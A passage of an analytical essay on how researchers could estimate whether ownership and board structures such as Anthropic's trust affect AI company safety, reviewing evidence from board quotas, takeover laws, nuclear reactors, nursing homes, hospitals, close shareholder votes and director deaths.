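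Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, found that the minister had withdrawn his support the next day. Share prices did not move significantly on the Friday, but fell by 1.99% on the Monday, after news that made a quota less likely. Taken at face value, the fall would mean investors had wanted the quota.

Even that conclusion would go too far, because share prices tend to move together. When the same news reaches every company at once, 94 companies do not provide 94 independent pieces of evidence. If each pair of companies has a correlation of ρ, the true standard error is larger than the simple one by a factor of

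√(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With 94 companies and a typical correlation of 0.10, the factor is 3.2, so they provide about as much information as nine independent companies. Once Eckbo and colleagues allowed for the correlation, neither the five-day fall nor the Monday fall was statistically significant.

A later announcement shows that the only-through condition can easily fail. Norwegian share prices rose more than usual around 8 March 2002, the day newspapers reported that the government would propose a quota law. On the same day, parliament approved a huge gas project in the Barents Sea. Foreign oil companies listed in Oslo, which the quota didn't cover, rose by a similar amount.

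The claim about long-term losses has a similar weakness. Ahern and Dittmar used the share of women on each board in 2002 as an instrument for later changes to the board. This works only if the 2002 share was related to later company value only through the quota. But companies that already had women directors tended to be larger, and larger companies did better in the financial crisis. Eckbo and colleagues got a similar estimated effect when they used 2002 sales as the instrument instead.

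They also re-examined a study by Matsa and Miller, which used difference-in-differences and found that the quota had reduced profits. These are the main results that changed:

| Original result | Change to the analysis | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices fell 2.57% over five days | Look at each day separately | No significant move on the day of the good news for the quota, and a fall after the bad news |
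| The five-day fall was significant at the 1% level | Allow for share prices moving together | Not significant |
| Companies further from the quota lost value | Leave out five state-controlled companies | Not significant |
| The same loss of value | Use boards from 2001, before companies began to adapt | About a third of the size, and not significant |
| Profits fell by about 2.7% of assets up to 2009 | Extend the data to 2013 | Not significant |

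This shows that the evidence for a large loss in company value depended on a few choices, including how to treat five companies and which year to end the data. The quota may still have affected company value. The results of a study of AI boards could easily depend on just as few choices. If new directors arrived just before a big jump in what models can do, the jump might affect the results as the financial crisis did in Norway.

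### Laws against hostile takeovers

Takeover laws are also relevant to special ownership. Starting in the 1980s, many American states made it harder to buy a company against its board's wishes. Like Anthropic's trust, these laws were supposed to protect managers and directors from some of the pressure investors can apply. A company follows the corporate law of the state where it is registered, so economists could compare companies registered in states that had passed such a law with companies registered elsewhere. They used this comparison to study investment, wages, debt and many other outcomes.

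Atanasov and Black point to two critiques of this research. The legal scholars Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argue that the most studied laws hardly mattered, because companies already had a stronger defence against hostile takeovers. A board could adopt a "poison pill", which lets every shareholder except the hostile bidder buy new shares cheaply, making the takeover prohibitively expensive. If they are right, the shock does not meet the strength condition.

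A weak shock makes an effect hard to detect and also magnifies the bias from unrelated events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law raised the share of well-protected companies only from 90% to 95%, and that an unrelated local downturn cut investment at those companies by 1%. A researcher who divided the 1% drop by the 0.05 increase in the share of protected companies would wrongly conclude that protection from takeovers reduces investment by 20%.

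Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry object that the studies ignored the legal setting. A law's effect on a company depended on the state's other takeover laws, on court rulings about whether such laws were valid, and on the company's existing defences. Some companies had also lobbied for the law that protected them, so for them it was hardly an outside event. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these factors, the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially.

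The same questions apply to any legal change in the governance of AI companies. A rule that lets a board halt a release adds little to the board's power if the board could already dismiss the chief executive. If a company helped write the rule, its later safety record partly reflects its reasons for wanting the rule.

### When laws arrive at different times

States passed their takeover laws in different years, which helps rule out a single recession or boom as the explanation for the results. But the usual regression uses companies already under a law as controls for those that come under it later. If the law's effect grows over time, this can give the estimate the wrong sign.

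Take two companies that would each have 10 incidents every year without a law. The law prevents one incident in its first year and four in its second:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, under the law from year 2 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Company B, under the law from year 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Between years 1 and 2, company A's incidents fall by one and company B's stay the same, so the estimate is −1, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, company B comes under the law and its incidents fall by one, but company A's fall by three. With A as the control, the law appears to cause two extra incidents at B. The standard regression averages the two comparisons and gives +0.5, although the law prevented an average of two incidents in each year that a company was under it.

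The effects of governance changes are quite likely to grow over time, because new directors need time to learn the business and replace managers. Researchers can avoid faulty comparisons by using only companies that the law has not yet reached as controls. When Andrew Baker, David Larcker and Charles Wang re-examined published studies with methods that avoid these comparisons, many of the results changed substantially. But such methods need some companies that the law does not yet cover, and in an industry with five leading companies there may soon be none left.

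### When many researchers use the same law

Good shocks are scarce, so researchers reuse them. The 75 studies in Atanasov and Black's survey relied on only 41 different shocks. Each study may be sound by itself, but studies that share a shock together test so many outcomes that some will look significant by chance, and those are the most likely to be published.

If researchers test 100 outcomes, an estimate has to be about 3.5 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2, to keep the chance of even one false positive at about 5%. Davidson Heath and colleagues applied stricter standards of this kind to published findings on the takeover laws and on an experiment in which the American stock-market regulator relaxed the rules on short selling for some companies. They concluded that many of those findings may be false positives.

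Reusing the same law across studies can also undermine the only-through condition. If one study shows that a law changed managers' pay and another shows that it changed borrowing, researchers can't simply assume that the law affected safety only through the board. The changes in pay and borrowing may have affected safety too.

AI researchers are likely to meet this problem early, because few laws will change the governance of AI companies and dozens of teams will want to test how each one affects incidents, cheating rates, release delays and safety budgets. The teams could reduce the damage by registering their outcomes in one shared public list before the law takes effect, so that readers can count the tests that found no effect.

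## Ownership and safety in nuclear power, nursing homes and other industries

The studies of banks and Norwegian boards measured share prices, loan losses and profits, but not how many people got hurt. In a few other industries, though, owners changed while government agencies were recording accidents, injuries or deaths. Most of these changes strengthened the profit motive, whereas Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are meant to restrain it. Studies of these changes therefore test the reverse of the claim about AI companies. If profit-driven owners make an industry more dangerous, owners with less to gain might make it safer.

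### Nuclear reactors

For four decades, regulated utilities ran America's nuclear reactors. Regulators let them charge prices that covered their costs, so a utility lost little when a reactor stood idle. Many states began to deregulate their electricity markets in the late 1990s. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that utilities then sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, whose revenue comes from selling electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

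In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used difference-in-differences to compare reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman reports fewer initiating events (unplanned emergency shutdowns), fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

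Her explanation is that accidents became expensive for the owner. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour takes in $60,000 an hour, so a week's shutdown costs about $10 million in revenue and saves little on fuel. The reactors also ran for more of the year after they were sold, which would normally give more chances for something to go wrong.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on initiating events and found several problems with the methods and data. After they corrected these, the estimated effect of a sale was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was consistently insignificant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009.

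When events are rare, two years can easily matter this much. Suppose the sold reactors have 40 initiating events a year between them. Chance alone typically moves that count by √40, or about 6, which is 16%, so two years with few events by chance can look like an effect of ownership.

Hausman responded to these criticisms in *Comment* (2019), a two-page reply in the same journal. The dispute is about initiating events, so it doesn't directly affect her results on fires, enforcement actions and radiation. Still, the evidence that the sales improved safety now looks weak. There is better evidence against a large deterioration, since neither side found that the sales made reactors less safe.

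Even if safety did improve, the new owners' motives might not be the reason. The sales coincided with the introduction of market prices and a wave of mergers that left three companies with more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A company that runs many reactors can apply what it learns at one to the others. The data also don't include a catastrophic accident, the outcome people fear most, so Hausman has to assume that fewer small failures mean a lower risk of a large one.

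### Nursing homes

Private-equity funds buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. The funds' managers keep a share of the profit. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happened to patients when such funds bought American nursing homes. They compared 1,674 homes that funds bought, in 128 deals, with other for-profit homes. The main analysis covers 4.2 million short-stay patients of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. About one in six died during the stay or in the following 90 days.

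Mortality rose by 0.3 percentage points after a purchase, or 2% of the average. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, who were less likely to die wherever they went, so comparing each home with its own past probably understates the harm.

To deal with this, the researchers used distance as an instrument. People tend to choose a nursing home nearby, and half of these patients lived within 4.8 miles of theirs. For each patient, the researchers calculated

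differential distance = miles to the nearest private-equity home − miles to the nearest other home

Few people choose where to live according to which fund might buy the local nursing home, so patients with high and low values of this measure should be about equally ill. The two groups were very similar in the characteristics the researchers could check, such as age and cognitive impairment. Yet being five miles closer to a private-equity home by this measure made a patient 2.6 percentage points more likely to enter one. Using only this part of the variation in patients' choices, Gupta and colleagues estimated that entering a private-equity home raised mortality by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average. The version published in 2024 has the same figure.

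The estimate rests on a very small difference in deaths, which takes a sample of millions to detect. If a five-mile difference in distance leads an extra 2.6% of patients to go to private-equity homes, and each then faces a risk of death 2 percentage points higher, overall mortality rises by 0.026 × 2 ≈ 0.05 percentage points, or one extra death per 2,000 patients.

The instrument would give a biased estimate if areas near private-equity homes differed in some other way that affects survival. Adjusting for local income, poverty and similar factors hardly changed the result, and the researchers found no meaningful effect when they pretended the purchases had happened earlier. A bigger limitation is that funds tended to buy larger, more urban and lower-rated homes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully solve this, so the estimate applies to the kind of home that funds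 bought.

Changes in staffing may explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do more of the medical work, and mortality rose proportionally less among the sickest patients (8%) than among the rest (14%). Competition may also matter. An earlier study that Gupta and colleagues discuss found that private-equity owners increased nurse staffing in competitive local markets and reduced it in concentrated ones.

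### Injuries at work

Private-equity ownership seems to have had the opposite effect on injuries at work. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, followed 395 workplaces of 114 listed American companies that private-equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that no fund had bought. Over the four years after a purchase, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the matched workplaces, or 11% to 15% of the rate before the purchase. The fall began in the second year.

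Employers report these injuries themselves, so the new owners might have reported a smaller share of them. Cohn and colleagues therefore looked at unannounced government safety inspections. Inspectors also found violations less often after a buyout, which makes it less likely that only the reporting changed.

The main problem is again that funds choose which companies to buy. They may look for badly run companies that are about to improve, and Cohn and colleagues warn that buyouts are not random. Workplaces that closed soon after a purchase also drop out of the data. It is still informative that injuries fell at listed companies but showed no clear, lasting fall at companies that were already private before a fund bought them. One possible reason for the difference is that a buyout frees a listed company from pressure to show quick profits, although the researchers call this speculative.

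Changes to the board don't seem to explain the improvement. Injuries did not fall more where the new owners replaced the chair or added directors, and they fell less where the chief executive was new. In interviews, executives credited changes in daily operations and closer monitoring, including more collection of safety data, which a researcher could not have found by comparing only lists of directors.

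Evidence from the Netherlands is less favourable but doesn't contradict the injury study. *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health* found no sign that buyouts harmed the health of 56,000 employees, but those in poorer health lost far more income.

### Hospitals that become for-profit

Hospital conversions are closer to the debate about AI companies, because they change an organisation's legal purpose as well as its owner. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, studied 73,503 admissions of Medicare patients to 3,645 hospitals between 1984 and 1995. Of these hospitals, 133 converted from public or non-profit to for-profit status. They compared each converted hospital with its own record from five or more years before it converted, and used the other hospitals to remove general trends.

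One to two years after a conversion, patients were about 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year of admission. This is a large increase, since 27% of all patients in the study died within a year, but the estimate is imprecise. Only 2,592 admissions came from the converting hospitals, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 17 points. The increase had disappeared from the third year on.

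Deaths within 30 days rose by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. That fits a theory Picone and colleagues set out before their results. Outsiders can easily link an early death to a hospital, but not one months later, so a profit-seeking hospital has more reason to save money on care that affects long-term survival.

Hospitals often convert to for-profit status because they are in financial trouble, which could itself raise mortality. However, mortality had not been rising before the conversions. It also didn't rise at hospitals that switched from for-profit to public or non-profit status, which suggests that the disruption of changing owners was not the cause. Those hospitals didn't clearly become safer either, so removing the profit motive may not reverse the effect of adding it. Their mortality was lower three years after the switch than at the start of the comparison,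 but it had already been about as low three to four years before the switch.

A later study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status with 631 similar hospitals and found no difference in mortality (HealthDay, *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins*, 2014). Jha told the Harvard Gazette that a hospital's profit status is "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve care (*Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014). The study covers more conversions and more recent ones, so the 9-point estimate is probably too high for hospitals today, although matching can't remove unmeasured differences between the two groups of hospitals.

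*Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) deals better with the selection problem. Some states made hospital conversions harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. The study uses the number of such hurdles in each state and year, up to three, as an instrument for conversion. Among 5,064 hospitals, 509 converted between 1991 and 2019. Conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms and treat fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Patient satisfaction also fell. The main threat to these findings is that states may have tightened their laws for reasons that also affected hospitals. The researchers found no link between the legal changes and lobbying, elections or the local economy, but they had only 29 changes to study.

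They also found interference, since emergency rooms at nearby non-profit hospitals became busier after a conversion. The newly for-profit hospitals replaced doctors on their boards with business-school graduates.

Studies also disagree about whether private-equity purchases of hospitals raise mortality. A study of 49 acquired hospitals found that more Medicare patients died in their emergency departments after the purchase, and staff cuts were a likely cause (reported in Applied Radiology, *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality*, 2025). Another study found administrative job cuts and lower patient satisfaction but no rise in mortality (described in Healthcare Economist, 2025).

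### Companies that foundations own

None of these studies covers the arrangement most like OpenAI's, in which a charitable foundation controls a business that also has ordinary investors. This arrangement is common in Denmark, where foundations control the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Non-profit hospitals are a poor substitute for such companies because they have no shareholders who expect a return.

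Comparing injuries or product recalls at Danish companies with and without a foundation owner would introduce selection bias, since founders who give their company away probably differ from those who sell it. Using only companies that exist today would also leave out foundation-owned companies that did not survive. A better comparison might use founders who left their company to a foundation because they had no children. Having no children has little to do with how safe the factories were, but the founder's death would also change the management, which could affect safety.

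### Why the results differ

Three conditions could explain why profit-driven owners seem to do harm in some industries and not in others:

| Industry | What harm costs the owner | What buyers or workers can see | What regulators can do | Result of stronger profit motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Sales lost during a shutdown | Buyers of electricity see almost nothing | Shut the plant | No clear harm, perhaps some benefit |
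| Workplaces of listed companies | Lost working time, lawsuits, fines | Workers see many of the hazards | Inspect without warning and fine | Fewer injuries |
| Nursing homes | Little, since public insurers pay a fixed daily rate whatever the quality | Patients see little and hardly respond to ratings | Set standards and publish ratings | More deaths |
| Hospitals | Little, if patients die months later | Patients see the rooms and the food, but not later survival | Block a conversion, in some states | Studies disagree |

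The most important factor seems to be how much money the owner loses when safety or quality is poor. People who buy electricity can't tell how safe the reactor is, yet safety did not decline when owners stood to lose money from shutdowns. In nursing homes, quality fell mainly where Medicare supplied an above-average share of revenue. The regulator matters partly because it makes poor safety expensive for the owner. Hausman thinks her result depends heavily on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and might not hold under weaker rules.

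However, this explanation came after the results, and it would be easy to find another that fits four industries. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, most of which remain untested.

### The same conditions at AI companies

Everyday failures already cost AI companies money. A business whose files an AI agent deletes may switch to another provider, so even an owner who cares only about profit has reason to prevent such failures. But profit can give owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and a $20 billion safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard prevents an expected $50 billion of harm, so it is worth having. But the owners' own expected loss is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the safeguard would cost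 them more than they could expect it to save them.

The timing of costs also differs between nuclear power and AI. An unsafe reactor stands idle and earns nothing, so safety and sales go together. An AI company that delays a model to finish its tests loses sales immediately, while a hasty release may never cause a visible accident. Hausman adds that an owner may skip repairs at a plant that is about to close, because it has few future profits to protect. An AI company that is running out of money or falling far behind its rivals could have the same incentive to neglect safety. The first condition therefore favours preventing routine failures but works against preventing catastrophic ones.

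The second condition supports the same conclusion. Business customers can test whether a model does their work reliably, and they are better informed than most nursing-home patients. But they can't easily tell whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and most of the victims would not be customers. Published safety tests could help, but the weak response to nursing-home ratings suggests that publishing a score may not change what people buy.

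Weak regulation is the clearest reason to think that profit-driven ownership could make AI companies less safe. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than the reactor in the earlier example earns in 17 hours. Outside evaluators need an AI company's consent to work inside it, whereas workplace inspectors can turn up unannounced. If regulation became much stricter, ownership might matter less, because even a purely profit-driven owner would have a reason to be careful.

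So for the worst harms, AI companies look more like nursing homes than nuclear plants. This is a reason to think special ownership could help, but the analogy can't show that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation does.

### Why the numbers don't transfer

External validity is the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another. The estimate for nursing homes could be exactly right and still not apply to AI, because an 11% rise in deaths within 90 days has no equivalent at a company that releases models. The change in ownership isn't equivalent either, since a fund that borrows heavily and plans to sell within a few years is very different from ordinary shareholders, and a trust is not simply the reverse of such a fund.

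Researchers can sometimes adjust an estimate to fit a new setting by reweighting the groups in their data. For example, mortality rose by 8% among high-risk nursing-home patients and by 14% among the others, so the rise should be closer to 8% in a home where most patients are high-risk. Researchers can't make this adjustment for AI companies, because the data include none. Averaging across industries doesn't help either, because a 13% fall in factory injuries and an 11% rise in nursing-home deaths average out to a 1% fall, which is wrong for both industries.

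The studies are more useful as a guide to what to measure. In nursing homes and hospitals, staffing fell along with the quality of care, so a study of AI companies should track the number of safety staff. It should also look for harm that is hard to trace to the company, and run for several years. Injuries didn't fall until the second year after a buyout, so a study that stopped after one year would have missed the benefit. At converted hospitals, it would have mistaken a temporary harm for a lasting one, because the extra deaths had disappeared by the third year.

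## Close votes, sudden departures and stock-market listings

Investors choose which nursing homes and factories to buy, so anyone who studies a change of owner has to ask why they chose them. Economists have also looked for changes in governance that depend on luck. A proposal may pass by a handful of votes, a director may die suddenly, or the stock market may slump just as a company is about to list its shares. These events have little to do with how well the company was run beforehand.

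### Proposals that barely pass

Shareholders of American companies can put governance proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Companies where these proposals pass easily probably differ from those where they fail badly, but a company where a proposal gets 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it gets 49.9%. This makes the majority threshold a good cut-off for a regression discontinuity. *The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) used this design on 3,984 proposals from 1997 to 2007 to test whether stronger shareholder rights make companies more valuable.

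They combined it with an event study. The researcher first estimates from earlier data how a share usually moves with the market, then subtracts that from its movement on the day of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

If a is 0 and b is 1.2, and the share rises by 2% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return is 2% − 1.2% = 0.8%.

Event studies work badly when investors expect the news, because the price has already moved. Close votes get around this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposal would add 2% to a company's value and that the vote is binding:

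| Result | Chance of passing, according to investors | Already in the price | Price move after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes easily | 95% | 1.9% | +0.1% |
| Passes narrowly | 50% | 1% | +1% |
| Fails narrowly | 50% | 1% | −1% |
| Fails badly | 5% | 0.1% | −0.1% |

The price reactions to a narrow pass and a narrow failure differ by 2 percentage points, the proposal's full value. Lopsided votes hardly move the price, and Cuñat and colleagues found no significant reaction to them.

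On the day of the vote, a narrow pass led to an abnormal return 1.3 percentage points higher than a narrow failure. Most of the votes were only advisory, and boards ignored many of them. The researchers therefore divided the 1.3% by the increase in the chance that the company would adopt this proposal or a later one that it encouraged. Their figures imply a combined increase of about 0.46:

value of adopting a proposal = 1.3% / 0.46 ≈ 2.8%

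This is good evidence about shareholder value, but it has little bearing on AI safety. Many of the close votes were about removing defences against takeovers. Only 8.8% of the 1,061 proposals about boards passed, and proposals for more independent boards had a weaker effect. The proposals also gave shareholders more power, whereas Anthropic's trust gives them less. If the result applied to Anthropic, it would suggest that the trust costs shareholders money, which could be true whether or not the trust makes the company safer.

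*Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2013) applied the same method to 2,729 proposals on social and environmental issues, such as cutting emissions or banning discrimination. A narrow pass raised the share price by 0.92% relative to a narrow failure. Companies adopted about 52% of the proposals that passed, which implies that adopting a proposal raised the share price by about 1.77% (0.92/0.52). Labour productivity and sales growth also rose in later years.

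This estimate is less certain because only 61 of the proposals came within five percentage points of the threshold. In Cuñat and colleagues' data, abnormal returns on the day of a meeting had a standard deviation of 2.3%. If returns in Flammer's data varied as much, a simple comparison of the 61 closest votes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.7%, almost twice the estimate. Flammer instead fitted a curve through all the votes on each side of the threshold. This uses more data, but it lets proposals with 10% support influence the estimated effect at 50%.

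### Why AI companies have few informative votes

At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote. If everyone votes, a proposal that only the founders support passes with 50.1%, and one that everyone except the founders supports fails with 49.9%. The founders' wishes, not luck, would decide such a close vote, and those wishes are probably related to how they treat safety.

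Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority has the same effect at Meta, as does the joint majority of Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet. A researcher who counted only the outside shareholders' votes would have little reason to expect a change in conduct where their support crosses 50%, because no rule takes effect there and Zuckerberg can ignore 51% of those votes as easily as 49%.

A vote by Anthropic's employees could be more informative. If the nominating committee refuses the trust's choice for one of the trust's board seats, the employees may have to decide who fills it, and the founders hold none of the Class E shares that employees vote with. A close result would decide the seat almost by chance. But this would be only one vote, and Cuñat and colleagues needed hundreds.

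Board votes are too small for this design. When seven directors split four to three, one director switching sides changes the vote share by 14 percentage points, and each director presumably had reasons for their vote.

Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, and neither has a shareholder with a majority of the votes, so their annual meetings could in principle produce close votes on AI safety. Such votes would probably be rare, since about three-quarters of the social and environmental proposals in Flammer's data got less than 20% support.

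### Directors who die suddenly

A director may resign because the company is in trouble, but a fatal heart attack has nothing to do with the company's prospects. *The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) therefore examines how share prices moved when American directors died suddenly between 1994 and 2007.

A director's death is useful evidence only if investors did not expect it. Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen's 2008 draft started with 698 director deaths and kept 270. It included heart attacks, strokes, accidents and deaths that newspapers called unexpected, but left out cancer and complications after surgery, among other causes. The final study covers 229 directors, 108 of them independent. Share prices fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director's death, or about $35 million for a company of average size, according to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST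 (2011).

The large number of deaths matters because share prices are noisy. If unrelated news typically moves a share by 2.3%, the average over 108 companies typically moves by only 2.3%/√108, or 0.22%. An average fall of 0.85% therefore stands out clearly, whereas a fall of that size after a single death couldn't be distinguished from ordinary price movements.

The fall was larger when the director had held the swing vote, chaired the board or sat on the audit committee. It was smaller when the current chief executive had appointed the director, which fits the theory that chief executives bargain for friendlier boards. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the average fall because only the timing of the deaths was random, not which companies had let the chief executive choose directors.

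When a director dies suddenly, the fall in the share price also reflects the loss of that particular person. *Powerful Independent Directors* (Fogel, Ma and Morck, 2014) found that only the sudden deaths of well-connected independent directors significantly reduced shareholder value. Nguyen and Nielsen tried to separate independence from ability by studying people who sat on several boards, since the same person can be independent at one company and an insider at another. They found that independence had value of its own. But investors expect someone to fill the seat after a death, so the price reaction doesn't show what would happen if the company abolished it.

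Even a director's death can affect a company other than through governance. Researchers at Rice University studied 296 deaths of independent directors and found that companies made almost 4% fewer acquisitions afterwards, relative to companies without a death. They suggest that the death may have reminded chief executives of their own mortality, according to McKnight's Senior Living. If so, chief executives became more cautious for reasons unrelated to the board's supervision. In a study of AI safety, the same reaction could make it look as if losing a director improved safety.

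### Departures from AI boards

Among exits from AI companies' governing bodies, resignations for outside reasons come closest to this design. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, left OpenAI's board in November 2025 after Congress published his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The emails had nothing to do with how OpenAI handled its models, so in this respect his resignation is nearly as useful for causal evidence as a sudden death.

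The effect of Summers's departure is hard to isolate because OpenAI had completed its restructuring about three weeks earlier, and its memorandum with California's attorney general had just set out the powers of the Safety and Security Committee. Any of these events could have changed OpenAI's conduct that winter. Summers also didn't sit on that committee, so even a perfect study of his departure would reveal little about the committee.

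Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust in April 2024 to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, apparently for reasons unrelated to any problem at Anthropic. In August 2024, Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before their release. If Anthropic tested its models more carefully after that, the cause might be a stronger outside evaluator rather than a weaker trust, so the departure probably fails the only-through condition.

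The trust also had little power to lose at the time, because it could elect only one of Anthropic's five directors. Another founding trustee, Jason Matheny, had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he led, so Christiano's departure left three trustees. By October 2026, only one of the five founding trustees remained, so comparing the trust's early and later years would mix the effect of its growing powers with that of its changing membership.

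The vacancy that opened on Anthropic's board in May 2026 is more promising, because the trust temporarily lost its majority of the sitting directors. Researchers with access to board papers could compare how the board handled releases before and during the vacancy. They would need to know why the director left and why the seat stayed empty for months. Managers may also have expected the trust to fill the seat soon and behaved as if it still had its majority.

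Studying one seat can't establish an average effect, but it can show what the person holding it did. For example, if managers stopped getting detailed questions about dangerous abilities after Christiano left, he had probably been the one asking them. That would be useful evidence about expertise on the trust, although it wouldn't show that the questions had made any model safer.

### Market swings as an instrument

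Companies often go public after a breakthrough. Their next inventions then tend to be less impressive even if the listing changes nothing, so comparing companies before and after a listing is misleading. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) instead compares companies that completed a listing with companies that applied for one but withdrew. This helps because both groups were at a similar stage, but companies may withdraw for reasons related to their research.

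To remove that bias, Bernstein used an instrument, the return on the NASDAQ (a stock-market index with many technology companies) in the two months after a company applied to list. During those months the company offers its shares to investors, and it is more likely to abandon the listing if the market falls. Almost a third of the listings that companies abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were in 2000, when the dot-com bubble collapsed (Stanford GSB, 2013).

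The simplest estimate divides the difference in outcomes between companies that were lucky and unlucky with the market by the difference in their listing rates, as in a regression discontinuity where not every company complies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85% of the lucky companies and 65% of the unlucky ones list, and that the lucky companies' later patents get 8% fewer citations. The estimated effect of listing is then −8%/0.20, or −40%. The division is necessary because luck changed the decision at only a fifth of the companies, and those companies must account for the whole difference in citations.

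An instrument has to meet much the same conditions as a change in the law:

- **It must be strong.** NASDAQ returns strongly predicted whether companies listed, mostly because of market falls.
- **It must be as good as random.** Companies that applied in the same year should have been similar whether or not the market then fell. In Bernstein's 2011 draft, they did not differ significantly in their finances, age or earlier patents.
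- **It must affect the outcome only through the listing.** A market fall might also signal fewer opportunities for new technology. Bernstein compared each patent's citations with those of other patents from the same year and field, so a slump across a whole field should cancel out. Market returns at other times, when they could not affect the decision to list, also had no effect on later innovation.

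Bernstein estimated that going public reduced citations per patent by about 40% over the five years after a company applied to list. The number of patents did not change, but skilled inventors were more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less important work. The companies made up for part of the loss by hiring new inventors and buying other companies.

As with a legal cut-off, the estimate applies only to companies whose decision the instrument changed, here those that would have decided differently under different market conditions.

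### Anthropic's stock-market listing

When it announced its confidential draft filing, Anthropic wrote that the offering would "depend on market conditions and other factors". Bernstein's instrument relies on this kind of dependence. The company filed publicly on 26 October 2026 and its shares began trading on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

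But nobody can estimate an instrument's effect from one company. Bernstein's sample had more than 2,000 technology companies, according to SSTI, an American organisation that promotes innovation. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, so a listing by OpenAI would make three recent listings among leading AI developers. Anthropic's shares also opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and demand was so strong that the company could probably have listed in a much weaker market. If so, market conditions didn't determine whether Anthropic listed, and the instrument isn't informative about companies like it.

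Even with a larger sample of AI companies, the only-through condition would be hard to meet. News about AI now moves the whole stock market, so a fall in the NASDAQ may mean that AI companies will have less money for computing power and safety staff, whether or not they list. Bernstein's remedy of comparing each company with others in its field would remove some of this bias. It could also introduce an error, because a listing that gives one AI company $81.3 billion may make its rivals hurry.

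Anthropic's listing also changed several things at once. Just before the listing was complete, the company issued the share that gives the founders their majority. The listing itself brought in public shareholders, a lot of cash and new disclosure duties. If Anthropic's safety record changed in 2027, a researcher could at best attribute the change to all of these together.

In the 2011 draft of Bernstein's paper, the decline in innovation was smaller, and inventors were less likely to leave, when the chief executive also chaired the board and was presumably harder to dismiss. Anthropic's founders are even better protected from dismissal, so stock-market pressure may affect the company less than it affected those in Bernstein's sample.

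Patent citations don't measure safety, but the departures of inventors are a reason to track whether safety researchers leave after a listing. Companies usually bar staff from selling shares for a fixed period after a listing. If unusually many safety researchers leave Anthropic just after they can first sell, the listing is a more likely cause than if they leave gradually over several years.

### The trust's timetable

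Anthropic's trust gained its right to elect directors in steps, which looks like a natural experiment if the dates were fixed in advance. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the original plan as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, after a certain time or once the company had raised enough money.

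A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the charter's rule for the last step, when the trust gains the right to its third director. This would happen on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. AI Lab Watch, which also published the post on its own blog, gives the expected dates as July 2024 for the second director and November 2024 for the third.

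The calendar date for the last step was fixed in advance, but the money came in before then and brought the step forward by two and a half years. A comparison of Anthropic before and after this step would therefore partly measure its commercial success.

The eight-month delay is more useful because, once the board had made its determination, apparently around March 2024, the November date no longer depended on how well the company was doing that autumn. A researcher could compare Anthropic's conduct in the weeks before and after that date. Managers could have adapted early, but slow growth in the company's wealth would still hardly explain a sudden change in November.

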